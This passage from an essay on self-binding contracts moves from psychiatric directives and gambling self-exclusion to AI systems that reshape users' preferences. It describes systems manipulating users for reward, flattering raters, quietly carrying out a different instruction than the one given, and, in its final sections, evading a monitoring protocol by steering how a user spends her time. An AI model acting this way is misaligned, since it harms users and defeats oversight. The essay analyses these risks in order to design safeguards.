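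In 1993 Dworkin applied this to Margo, a woman with advanced dementia who spent hours contentedly with the same magazines and ate heartily. He asked whether, if she had earlier signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment in such a state and then caught an easily treatable pneumonia, her doctors should withhold antibiotics. He thought they should. Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that Dworkin generally ranked "critical" interests, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole, above "experiential" interests in how it feels.

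In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) replied that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten the death of a patient who can still enjoy and take part in her life. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, she also objected that people who write directives may not foresee how they would experience life with dementia. Directives are often too brief to give specific advice. Three decades later, Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, still treat Margo's pneumonia as raising perplexing practical questions.

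Dworkin and Dresser disagree about people who can no longer decide for themselves, but Ruth still can. Dworkin would let her cancel last autumn's agreement because she is competent, and Dresser's argument favours the life she enjoys now. Neither gives the provider much reason to override her.

Dworkin does suggest that a demented patient may have lost the capacity that autonomy protects if the patient's choices are radically discontinuous with the values of his earlier life. Someone could try to extend this to Ruth's indifference towards her friends. But religious converts and people who leave a cult also break with their earlier values, and few would want a law that let their former selves overrule them.

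The view that people know their own interests best also gives Ruth's case little support. Dworkin notes that people are poor judges of circumstances they have never experienced, and Ruth had never used the device when she signed. A year later she has used it, but the device may have produced her approval, so neither judgement is a reliable basis for a contract.

### What the law allows

A psychiatric advance directive is self-binding if it tells doctors to override the writer's later refusal of treatment. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles on the idea. The most common argument for it, made in 38 of them, was that it increases patients' autonomy, and the most common argument against, made in 26, was that it diminishes it. Both arguments can be right, because overriding a refusal stops a person doing what she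 now wants but may serve her long-term plans and the desires she most wants to act on. Ruth is an awkward case here too, because she now approves of her own contentment, so only her old plans, such as the degree, clearly favour enforcement.

Stephenson and colleagues also distinguish directives that take effect only when a patient has lost the capacity to decide from directives that override a refusal by a patient who still has that capacity. They recommend piloting the first kind. Much of the moral objection, including John Stuart Mill's argument that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, applies mainly to the second.

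The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding since 2008 and brought in new rules in 2020. Nauta and Meynen explain in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* that a judge can normally authorise compulsory care only if a mental disorder creates a risk of harm and no voluntary treatment would do. A patient can consent in advance to particular forms of care in a crisis, which may allow doctors to act earlier, though they still need a court's authorisation. Critics have called the current law as a whole a "bureaucratic monster". *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) warned under the old law that self-binding was meant to increase patients' power, and that too many detailed rules would threaten it.

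Several American states have partial versions of self-binding directives. In some, a patient can consent to treatment in advance or write a directive that she can't revoke while she lacks capacity. Germany makes ordinary advance directives binding in psychiatry as in the rest of medicine, but *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* notes that it has no explicit law on self-binding ones. Researchers from Germany, Britain and the Netherlands concluded that the benefits of self-binding directives clearly outweigh the risks, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2023). Some of these researchers wrote much of the recent research on the subject.

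England and Wales have chosen a weaker approach. The Mental Health Act 2025, which received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025 (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Mental Health Act 2025*), introduces advance choice documents, in which people record their wishes about treatment while they are well. Health bodies in England will have to give people information about the documents and help them write one (British Institute of Human Rights, *Five human rights changes in the Mental Health Act 2025*). Clinicians will have to "have regard" to the documents (the training firm Caredemy, *Understanding the 2025 Mental Health Act*), which means they must consider them but need not follow them. Most of the Act is not yet in force, and NHS Providers expects the first significant phase in 2028.

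None of these laws was written for a case like Ruth's, because she has no mental disorder, she keeps her capacity throughout, and nobody proposes to take her to hospital.

### How people use these arrangements

The best evidence of what patients think comes from *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people with bipolar disorder completed it. Of these, 77 per cent thought it was a good idea for an advance plan to hold even if the writer no longer agreed with it during an episode. Among the 565 written explanations analysed, 82 per cent favoured self-binding, 12 per cent rejected it and 7 per cent were undecided. Of those in favour, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking.

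Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the list responded, including carers, and they may have been unusually interested in planning ahead. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But a third of respondents knew compulsory detention from experience, and the share was higher among those who favoured self-binding (36 per cent) than among those who rejected it (25 per cent).

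A minority of 65 people rejected self-binding, and 26 of them said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. One wrote that mania made them happy and productive and moved their life on in important ways, and that a psychiatrist would never believe this. This person was apparently not in an episode when answering the survey, so their view is harder to dismiss than Ruth's satisfaction with a device that is still running.

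Few people sign such directives. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands, including 13 professionals, but despite great effort found only seven patients who had a directive and would take part. Most interviewees valued the directives. Some said that having one had persuaded patients to accept treatment voluntarily, without enforcement. The complaints were mostly practical. Hospitals sometimes learned of a directive a week too late, people forgot to update them, and one nurse practitioner had a case where the court missed its three-day deadline for giving permission, although everyone agreed it was urgent.

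No trial in this literature has tested self-binding, but several have tested ordinary advance directives. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) studied 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been in hospital against their will within the previous year. They offered a randomly chosen half help in writing a directive. The help came from a peer worker, someone who has had mental illness and is trained to support patients. Over the next year, 27.0 per cent of this group had a compulsory admission, against 39.9 per cent of the group with usual care. An earlier meta-analysis of five trials had found a similar effect, with a 25 per cent lower risk.

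The directives themselves may explain little of this. Only 107 of the 196 people offered help completed one, 29 used it in a crisis, and doctors followed it in 22 cases. Similar proportions of the two groups went into hospital, 36 and 40 per cent. All 79 people in the usual-care group who entered hospital did so against their will at least once, while 17 of the 70 in the other group went in only voluntarily. Talking to a peer worker may have made people more willing to accept help, or made clinicians more willing to ask. Everyone knew who was in which group, which could have affected how doctors classed an admission. The trial is good evidence that planning ahead with someone reduces coercion, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when an enforcer holds people to a plan they now reject.

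Gambling self-exclusion is probably the most widely used form of self-binding, and it is enforced by someone other than the gambler. In Britain, the GAMSTOP scheme lets people block themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. They can't cancel early, and the block continues after that period until they ask for it to end. Hundreds of thousands of people have signed up. Missouri's casino scheme, which began in 1996, originally excluded people for life, and anyone on the list who entered a casino risked arrest for trespassing. The state later let people apply to come off the list after five years.

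These schemes don't require anyone to show that a gambler has lost capacity, and refusing his money is far less intrusive than forced treatment. This makes them a better model for Ruth than psychiatric directives. But a determined gambler can find an unlicensed website, and the benefits are hard to measure because people who sign up have already decided to change. Ruth's provider would also have to do more than a bookmaker, who leaves the gambler as he was, because switching off the device would end a state of mind she likes.

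### The judge who comes back

A psychiatric crisis usually ends, and the recovered person can then review what her doctors did on her instructions and decide whether she was right to give them. One of Gergel's respondents described often coming out of an episode extraordinarily grateful not to have died by suicide. A Dutch patient told van Melle's team that she learned more each time she fell ill, and had revised her directive to name the medicines she liked and those she did not. Such patients write their directives from experience and can withdraw them once they recover.

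When Ruth signs, she has no earlier episode to learn from, and if the device stays on, she can never look back on it from outside. The later Ruth may say every year that the contract was a mistake, but neither she nor the provider can compare that with the view of someone who has recovered. Enforcing a contract doesn't always produce a recovered person who can judge it, either. If the Russian's wife refuses him, he is poorer but still a cynic, with no more sympathy for the peasants than before. Similarly, enforcement wouldn't restore the old values of a person whose device had permanently altered them.

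Ruth's device is better than that, because its effect fades. If the provider enforced a contract by switching it off, within days or weeks Ruth would be much as she was last autumn and could say what she thought. She might be furious about the flat mood and ask for the device back. Some people who are glad of their manias still reject their doctors' view of those episodes long after they have passed.

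### Triggers, second thoughts and enforcers

The contract needs a trigger, and a date is the easiest one to apply. If Ruth wants it to respond to harm, she has to describe the harm beforehand. One Dutch patient, whose directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", admitted that it was hard to tell where this ended and hypomania began. Another patient's sister rang the clinic to say things were going badly. The staff had seen the patient the day before and found nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. "If I stop caring about my friends" would be a poor trigger for Ruth, because she would be the one reporting how much she cared. The limits suggested earlier for a staged trial, such as six weeks without seeing either friend, would work better because other people could check them.

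Even if the trigger worked perfectly, Ruth would still be competent and would still object. The kind of psychiatric directive that Stephenson and colleagues recommend would never take effect, because she never loses capacity. A directive that overrode her anyway would have to rest on her earlier consent alone, and Parfit's ordinary view of promises, Dworkin and Dresser all give reasons to doubt that this is enough. The provider could still reply that it only sold her a product with fixed stopping dates, but that answer is weaker if she depends on the device, or if she would have bought it without the clause if the provider had offered that option.

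The contract may also wrongly call for removing the device when it has a good effect that Ruth didn't foresee. Suppose she wrote that she should lose the device if she dropped her degree, and she dropped it because, for the first time in years, she had the energy to apply for a job she loves. An enforcer that applied the clause literally would take the device away even though it had helped her recover. An enforcer with discretion might ask whether Ruth, when she wrote the clause last autumn, would have wanted it to apply in this case. But the more discretion the enforcer has, the more easily Ruth or its own interests can sway its decision.

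Whoever enforces a self-binding contract has interests that may affect how they apply it. The Russian's wife would live in comfort if she broke her promise, so her refusal goes against her own interest, which is some reason to trust it. Ruth's provider earns a fee for as long as it finds a reason not to act. Her sister earns nothing, but she misses the old Ruth and might apply the contract too eagerly. One of Gergel's respondents rejected self-binding partly because of a very controlling family. In van Melle's study, a psychologist working with a woman with an intellectual disability thought that the woman's partner and clinicians should check each other's influence on what she wrote. Ruth could similarly require her sister and an independent clinic to agree before anything happened, and GAMSTOP shows that a separate body can keep the self-exclusion list so that companies don't have to police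 their own customers. Because either the sister or the clinic could then block action, requiring both to agree suits a severe step, such as ending the device for good, better than a mild one.

### Binding herself to a return

A contract that permanently ended Ruth's use of the device would depend heavily on the accuracy of its trigger. One that only returned her to baseline to choose again, as in the return procedure already described, would depend on it less, because she could correct a false alarm. In the earlier example, adopting the device was worth 1 + 5(q − r), where q is the chance that a harmful change ends and r the chance that a good one does. Suppose that a clear trigger and a vague one both fire in 80 per cent of the cases where the device harms her, but that the clear one also fires in 20 per cent of the cases where it helps, and the vague one in 50 per cent. As before, 90 per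 cent of the people it helps and 40 per cent of those it harms ask for it back after a return.

| What the contract requires | Value with a clear trigger | Value with a vague trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The device ends for good when the trigger fires | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| She returns to baseline when the trigger fires, then chooses | 3.3 | 3.15 |
| She returns to baseline on a fixed date, then chooses | 3.5 | 3.5 |

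Permanently stopping the device is the best option only if the trigger fires in fewer than 30 per cent of the cases where the device is helping. A drinker who can't stop at one, or a gambler who has lost his house twice, may know himself well enough to write a trigger that accurate. Ruth has never used the device, so she probably can't write one, and a fixed date suits her better. The figures are invented and leave out the burden of the return. If stopping caused withdrawal, that burden would greatly reduce the value in the last row. All the figures are below 5, the value of waiting when Ruth could learn as much without trying the device.

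A return contract also requires the earlier Ruth to have less authority over the later one. She decides only that the later Ruth must spend some days or weeks without the device before choosing whether to have it. The Russian could similarly have asked his wife to promise to refuse until he had spent a summer living among the peasants. That might not have revived his ideals, but he would have found it harder to call her refusal tyranny.

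Ruth can still refuse on the day. She might have a fair reason for a short delay, such as her sister's wedding that weekend, so the contract should allow one postponement of a fixed length. It should not let her cancel the return, because the people who most need it may be the most likely to cancel. The return would also fail if she bought a rival's device to get through the flat week, so competing providers would need a shared list like the one for gamblers. That list would hold sensitive information about people's moods, which insurers and employers would want.

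The contract should have an end date. Ruth could bind herself for the first three returns, and the contract would then lapse unless she renewed it at the end of the third, before the device came back on. By then she would have seen herself both with and without the device several times, so she would be deciding from much the same sort of experience as the Dutch patient who rewrote her directive after each illness. If she dropped the contract then, the provider would have no good reason to hold her to what she signed before she had ever tried the device.

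## Reversibility rules for an AI that promotes wellbeing

An AI system runs Ruth's device and can adjust both the current and its conversations with her according to how she and other users respond. The safeguards so far assume a fixed product. If the system's developers score it on how satisfied people are later, it will tend to move people into states that nobody wants to leave, and a rule that covers only exits won't prevent this.

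Suppose the system can choose between two settings, each of which harms 200 of every 1,000 users. At the first setting, the harmed users still mind the harm, and 150 of them switch the current off. At the second, they stop minding, and only 10 switch it off. A regulator who requires only a working off switch would allow both settings. A stricter regulator who bans any setting that more than 5 per cent of users abandon would ban the first and allow the second. That would leave 190 harmed people with the current on instead of 50, and the second setting would probably get better satisfaction scores too.

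If the developers of an AI system let it try many settings and keep whichever score best six months later, it will drift towards those that reduce people's objections, even if it doesn't intend this and has no notion of consent.

### Bob and the one-off cost of changing someone

Most training methods score a system's actions against a person's preferences, which they treat as fixed. Carroll and colleagues model preferences that can change. At each step, the person has a "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects their judgement, including beliefs and moods. This state determines how the system's action is scored, and the action can change the state as well as the world. The same action can therefore score well with one version of a person and badly with another. If no course of action is best according to every version the person could become, the model alone doesn't determine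 what the system should do.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now would score the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that influences him at every one of H steps collects

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

The system breaks even over two steps and gains over any longer period. If each step is a week, it gains 5,000 in a year.

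The original Bob's objection counts only once, so a stronger objection only delays the point at which influencing him gives a higher total score. Even if he scored the first exposure at −10,000, a system that planned two years ahead would change him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the person can't change back. If the person's average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

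Bob returns to his old self as soon as the system leaves him alone for one step, so the system could undo the change at any time. But its score gives it no reason to, and the changed Bob would not ask it to.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the scores don't show that influencing Bob is wrong. If the system had coaxed him into exercises that he hated at first and later loved, the scores could be identical, and most people would approve. A regulator who saw only the scores could not tell Ruth's device from a good piano teacher.

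Making the system plan less far ahead would remove the incentive to change Bob, but it would create other problems. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. A system that planned only a week ahead would have little reason to dull Ruth's concern for her friends gradually, but it might choose whatever current lifted her mood most that week and ignore the withdrawal that followed.

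### Which version of Ruth should keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give such a system and find a flaw in each. Five of the objectives directly concern undoing a change.

| Objective | Who judges what the system does | What could go wrong for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Ruth at the end | The system turns her into someone who approves |
| Initial reward | Ruth last autumn | The system holds her to what she wanted while grieving |
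| Natural-shift reward | Ruth as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her to better values than she would have reached alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth at each moment, provided her preferences develop just as they would have without the system | The system can do almost nothing for her |
| Improvement by every reachable preference | Every version of Ruth the system could bring about | One version that objects is enough to block the device |

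Final reward constrains the system least. In Bob's case, the system can gain by influencing him even over a single step, because he judges the result after he has changed. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, since human raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then gain by flattering the rater or hiding information.

Initial reward, which judges an AI by the preferences a person starts with, can produce reward lock-in, because the easiest way to satisfy those preferences may be to keep them fixed. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and goes on encouraging those patterns even if he would later have come to question them. Similarly, if developers first measured Bob's preferences when he was already a conspiracy theorist,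 the system would pull him back whenever he began to recover. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies personalisation as one way in which current methods assume that preferences stay fixed, because an assistant takes the preferences it has just inferred as its target.

Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people again every few months may fail, because a person the system has locked in may repeat that they want to stay as they are. Ruth's provider could update its system with her answers every three months and learn each time that she wants the device on. Asking her after the current has worn off, as in the return procedure described earlier, is much better, provided the system hasn't also changed what she wants when the device is off.

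Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet. A system that acts on this ambition coaxes him into writing, and he hates it. He now scores each step of his life at −10, but the system keeps him writing because the earlier Derek would have approved. Natural-shift reward leads to the same result, since Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet if the system had left him alone.

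The constrained objective rules out all influence, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it allows the system only to do nothing. The last objective in the table, their own proposal, allows influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. This protects the original Ruth completely, but it also gives a veto to versions of her whose views deserve little weight, such as one who had come to regard any relief from grief as disloyal to her father. Kanwal and Tran object that in practice this objective would often recommend doing nothing.

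These small, invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. They suggest that a regulator shouldn't wait for developers to find the right score. The regulator can limit what a system does to Ruth whichever score the developers choose.

### Limits that don't depend on her wish to leave

Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on how an AI system may change people. One, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not much regret how things went, judged by the preferences they end up with. A contented Ruth would therefore pass however she became contented. Another, bounded influence, doesn't depend on her approval. It limits how far her preferences may differ from those she would have had under a reference policy, meaning some other way of treating her. The limit applies both to the difference at each moment and to the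 sum of the differences over time.

Suppose a clinic rates Ruth's concern for her friends out of 10 every week. Similar people without the device stay at 8, while her rating starts at 8 and falls by 0.1 a week. Nobody would notice such a small weekly change. But if the clinic allowed a gap of no more than 2, she would reach the limit after 20 weeks. If it limited the sum of the weekly gaps to 10, she would pass the limit in week 14. Brief changes also add less to the sum than lasting ones, so a gap of 2 that closed after a week would use up only 2 of the 10.

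Kanwal and Tran describe their limit on the gap at each moment as a limit on speed, but as written, it would let the system take Ruth all the way to the limit in the first week. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap grows from one week to the next. The other limits would still be needed, because a speed limit alone would let the system change Ruth by any amount, provided it went slowly.

The formula also compares average expected preferences, so influence equally likely to make Ruth cling to her friends or forget them could count as no change. The clinic would do better to measure the gap for each user and then look at the worst cases.

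A single limit on all changes would also treat relief from grief like loss of affection. Ruth asked for a better mood, so the limit on mood should be loose, and the limits on what she didn't ask to change should be tight. As a reference policy for an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be a better comparison than no teaching, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose existing course is harmful, as in addiction. For Ruth, a good bereavement counsellor might be the fairest comparison, since counselling also changes people.

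Automatic expiry, which the earlier renewal dates relied on, is a weaker limit than it looks. If Bob's influence lapsed every ten steps but the system could restart it at once, the system would lose 100 at each restart and still average 80 a step. Expiry removes the gain only if the original Bob has to agree before the influence restarts, because he would refuse.

The third limit is that someone other than the system keeps a record of what Ruth cared about before she started. The provider's own system is a poor place for that record because it could update its picture of her as she changed, or hold her to an outdated one. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that let their accumulated picture of a user override the user's latest instruction. In one public report, a user asked for one more image prompt as a final attempt. The assistant refused, listed the day's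 earlier "final" attempts, and called the requests procrastination.

Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people, in which some assistants openly resisted an instruction and others quietly carried out a different one. Fewer people completed the task when the assistant resisted, but what they sent matched their instruction. When the assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it, 75 per cent sent the letter, including 11 people who still said they wanted to cancel. The keeper of Ruth's record should therefore show it to her and argue with her openly if necessary, but never quietly act on it in her place.

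The last limit bars the system from influencing its own review. Kanwal and Tran separate what a system does from how it presents information, frames options and asks questions, and they assign the second to designers and institutions. They also review evidence that wording affects answers. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when doctors state the chance of survival than when they state the equivalent chance of death. If Ruth's system wrote the questions, it might get the answer it needed without changing the current.

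The ban has to cover training too. If the system is rewarded whenever Ruth agrees to continue, it can learn which conversations in the preceding months lead people to agree. Developers could still study the reviews and make changes themselves. The product would improve more slowly, but the system would no longer learn directly how to get people to agree.

### What developers' rules say about dependence

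*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and should avoid flattering people or encouraging excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources.

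The test of reflection has the same weakness as the earlier tests of approval, but Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to consider a person's long-term flourishing, and they list fostering isolation among the things people generally recognise as corrosive. Under that standard, Ruth's lost friendships would matter whether or not she minded. They warn against paternalism too, so Claude would have reason to raise the subject with her but not to manage her social life.

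OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organised around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The general principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) put more weight on users' freedom to use and customise the assistant as they liked. The newer wording suits Ruth better, because she already has plenty of freedom to use her device but may have lost some of her ability to choose against it.

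*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on people who may come to regret what they ask for. The passage rejects both models that aim at immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. GPT may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. An assistant that followed this passage could tell Ruth that she hadn't seen either friend since the spring, but it could not turn off the device on the grounds that she would have wanted that last autumn.

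Developers have also begun to measure dependence separately from satisfaction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to the Model Spec clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. Anthropic's scheme for grading how far conversations may disempower people counts attachment and dependency as factors that make other harms worse. It distinguishes someone who asks whether to send a message now from someone who hands over all their decisions, regardless of whether either is happy.

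These documents describe how the models are meant to behave. As KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes, OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic also want people to be able to correct their models and shut them down. This safeguard is better than Ruth's switch in one respect, because the people who control it need not be under the system's influence. But that control belongs to the company, which may have no reason to stop a model that keeps its customers content.

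### A protocol for Ruth

The limits and the earlier safeguards could work together as one procedure.

1. Before the system offers Ruth the device, an independent clinic records what she cares about, which changes she wants and what would make her stop. Once she has had the offer, she waits two weeks before confirming.
2. The clinic sets a wide limit on changes to her mood and narrow limits on changes to her other concerns. Each month it compares her with similar people who are still waiting for a device, and it pauses the current if she passes a limit.
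3. Every three months the current stops, on a date that the provider can't cancel. The assistant that talks to her stops too.
4. Once her answers have settled, the clinic shows her the record, tells her how her friendships, studies and health have fared, and asks whether she wants to continue. The device restarts only if she says yes.
5. The system may not raise the subject of the review or change the settings in the month before it. Neither its training nor the clinic's income depends on her answer.

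If the first review had not alerted Ruth to what was happening to her friendships, the limit on her concern for her friends would have stopped the current a few weeks later. Neither safeguard would have depended on her wanting to press the switch.

The procedure costs money and gives a clinic a detailed record of Ruth's private life. She might reasonably think a device that lifts her mood isn't worth this. A severely depressed patient would need a different version of the procedure, for the reasons given earlier.

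Suppose the limits, the record and the returns would each catch 60 per cent of harmful changes, and that their failures were unrelated. Together they would catch about 94 per cent, which is above the 80 per cent at which adopting the device was as good as waiting in the earlier example. But this assumes that harmful changes arise by accident. A system that searches for ways to raise satisfaction may try a hundred harmful ones, have 94 of them caught, and settle on one of the six that get through. The more ways it can try, the less protection a 94 per cent catch rate gives.

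### How a more capable system could get round it

A far more capable system could keep to every line of the protocol and still leave Ruth no better protected than her switch does.

The AI could leave her preferences alone and change how she spends her time. It could fill her evenings with things she enjoyed, always for good reasons, but at times that happened to be when her friends were free. She would still care about her friends just as much, so the clinic would find no gap. When the current stopped, she would be lonely and ask for it back. When the clinic told her that she had seen less of her friends, she would truthfully explain that she had been busy.

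The system could also change what Ruth wants when the device is off. The protocol assumes that the effects of the current fade, but the effects of a year of conversation wouldn't fade over a weekend. If the assistant had gradually persuaded her that her old friendships were childish, she would still believe it at the review. The limit on her concern for her friends might catch this, but nobody can list in advance everything she could stop caring about.

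The assistant can influence the record too. Ruth may have talked to it for years before it offered her a device, so it may already have partly shaped her baseline. If everyone uses similar assistants, the people on the waiting list will have shifted in the same direction, and the clinic's comparison will show no difference. The clinic's staff and Ruth's sister may also use the assistant, and the ban on raising the review would not stop it from making them a little more relaxed about how people like Ruth live.

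Regulators could test for such influence without knowing how it works. The provider would permanently give a random tenth of its users a plain timetable and reminder service instead of the assistant. If many more of the other users agreed at their reviews to continue, but their health and friendships were no better, the assistant would probably be shifting their answers. The test would expose steady influence on many people. It could miss influence on a few people, or on anything the regulators hadn't thought to measure, and it would fail if both groups were using another assistant at home.

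The safer response is to give the job to a less capable system. A simple controller could adjust the current within a range that a doctor had chosen, without talking to Ruth or knowing who her friends were. It would have few ways to influence her except through the current, which the clinic could measure. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements on a system should grow with its influence, and that simpler methods may be adequate for systems with little influence. Ruth would lose some benefits, since a more capable assistant might notice that she was sleeping badly or encourage her to ring a friend. She could still have such an assistant, as long as a different company ran it and gained nothing from her use of the device.

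For some systems, no set of limits may be enough. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if hardly any action would be an improvement under every set of preferences a person could come to have, developers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. That conclusion would be hard to accept when someone is in danger of dying of depression, and a doctor might reasonably take the risk. Ruth, who felt flat after a bereavement, could see a counsellor instead.
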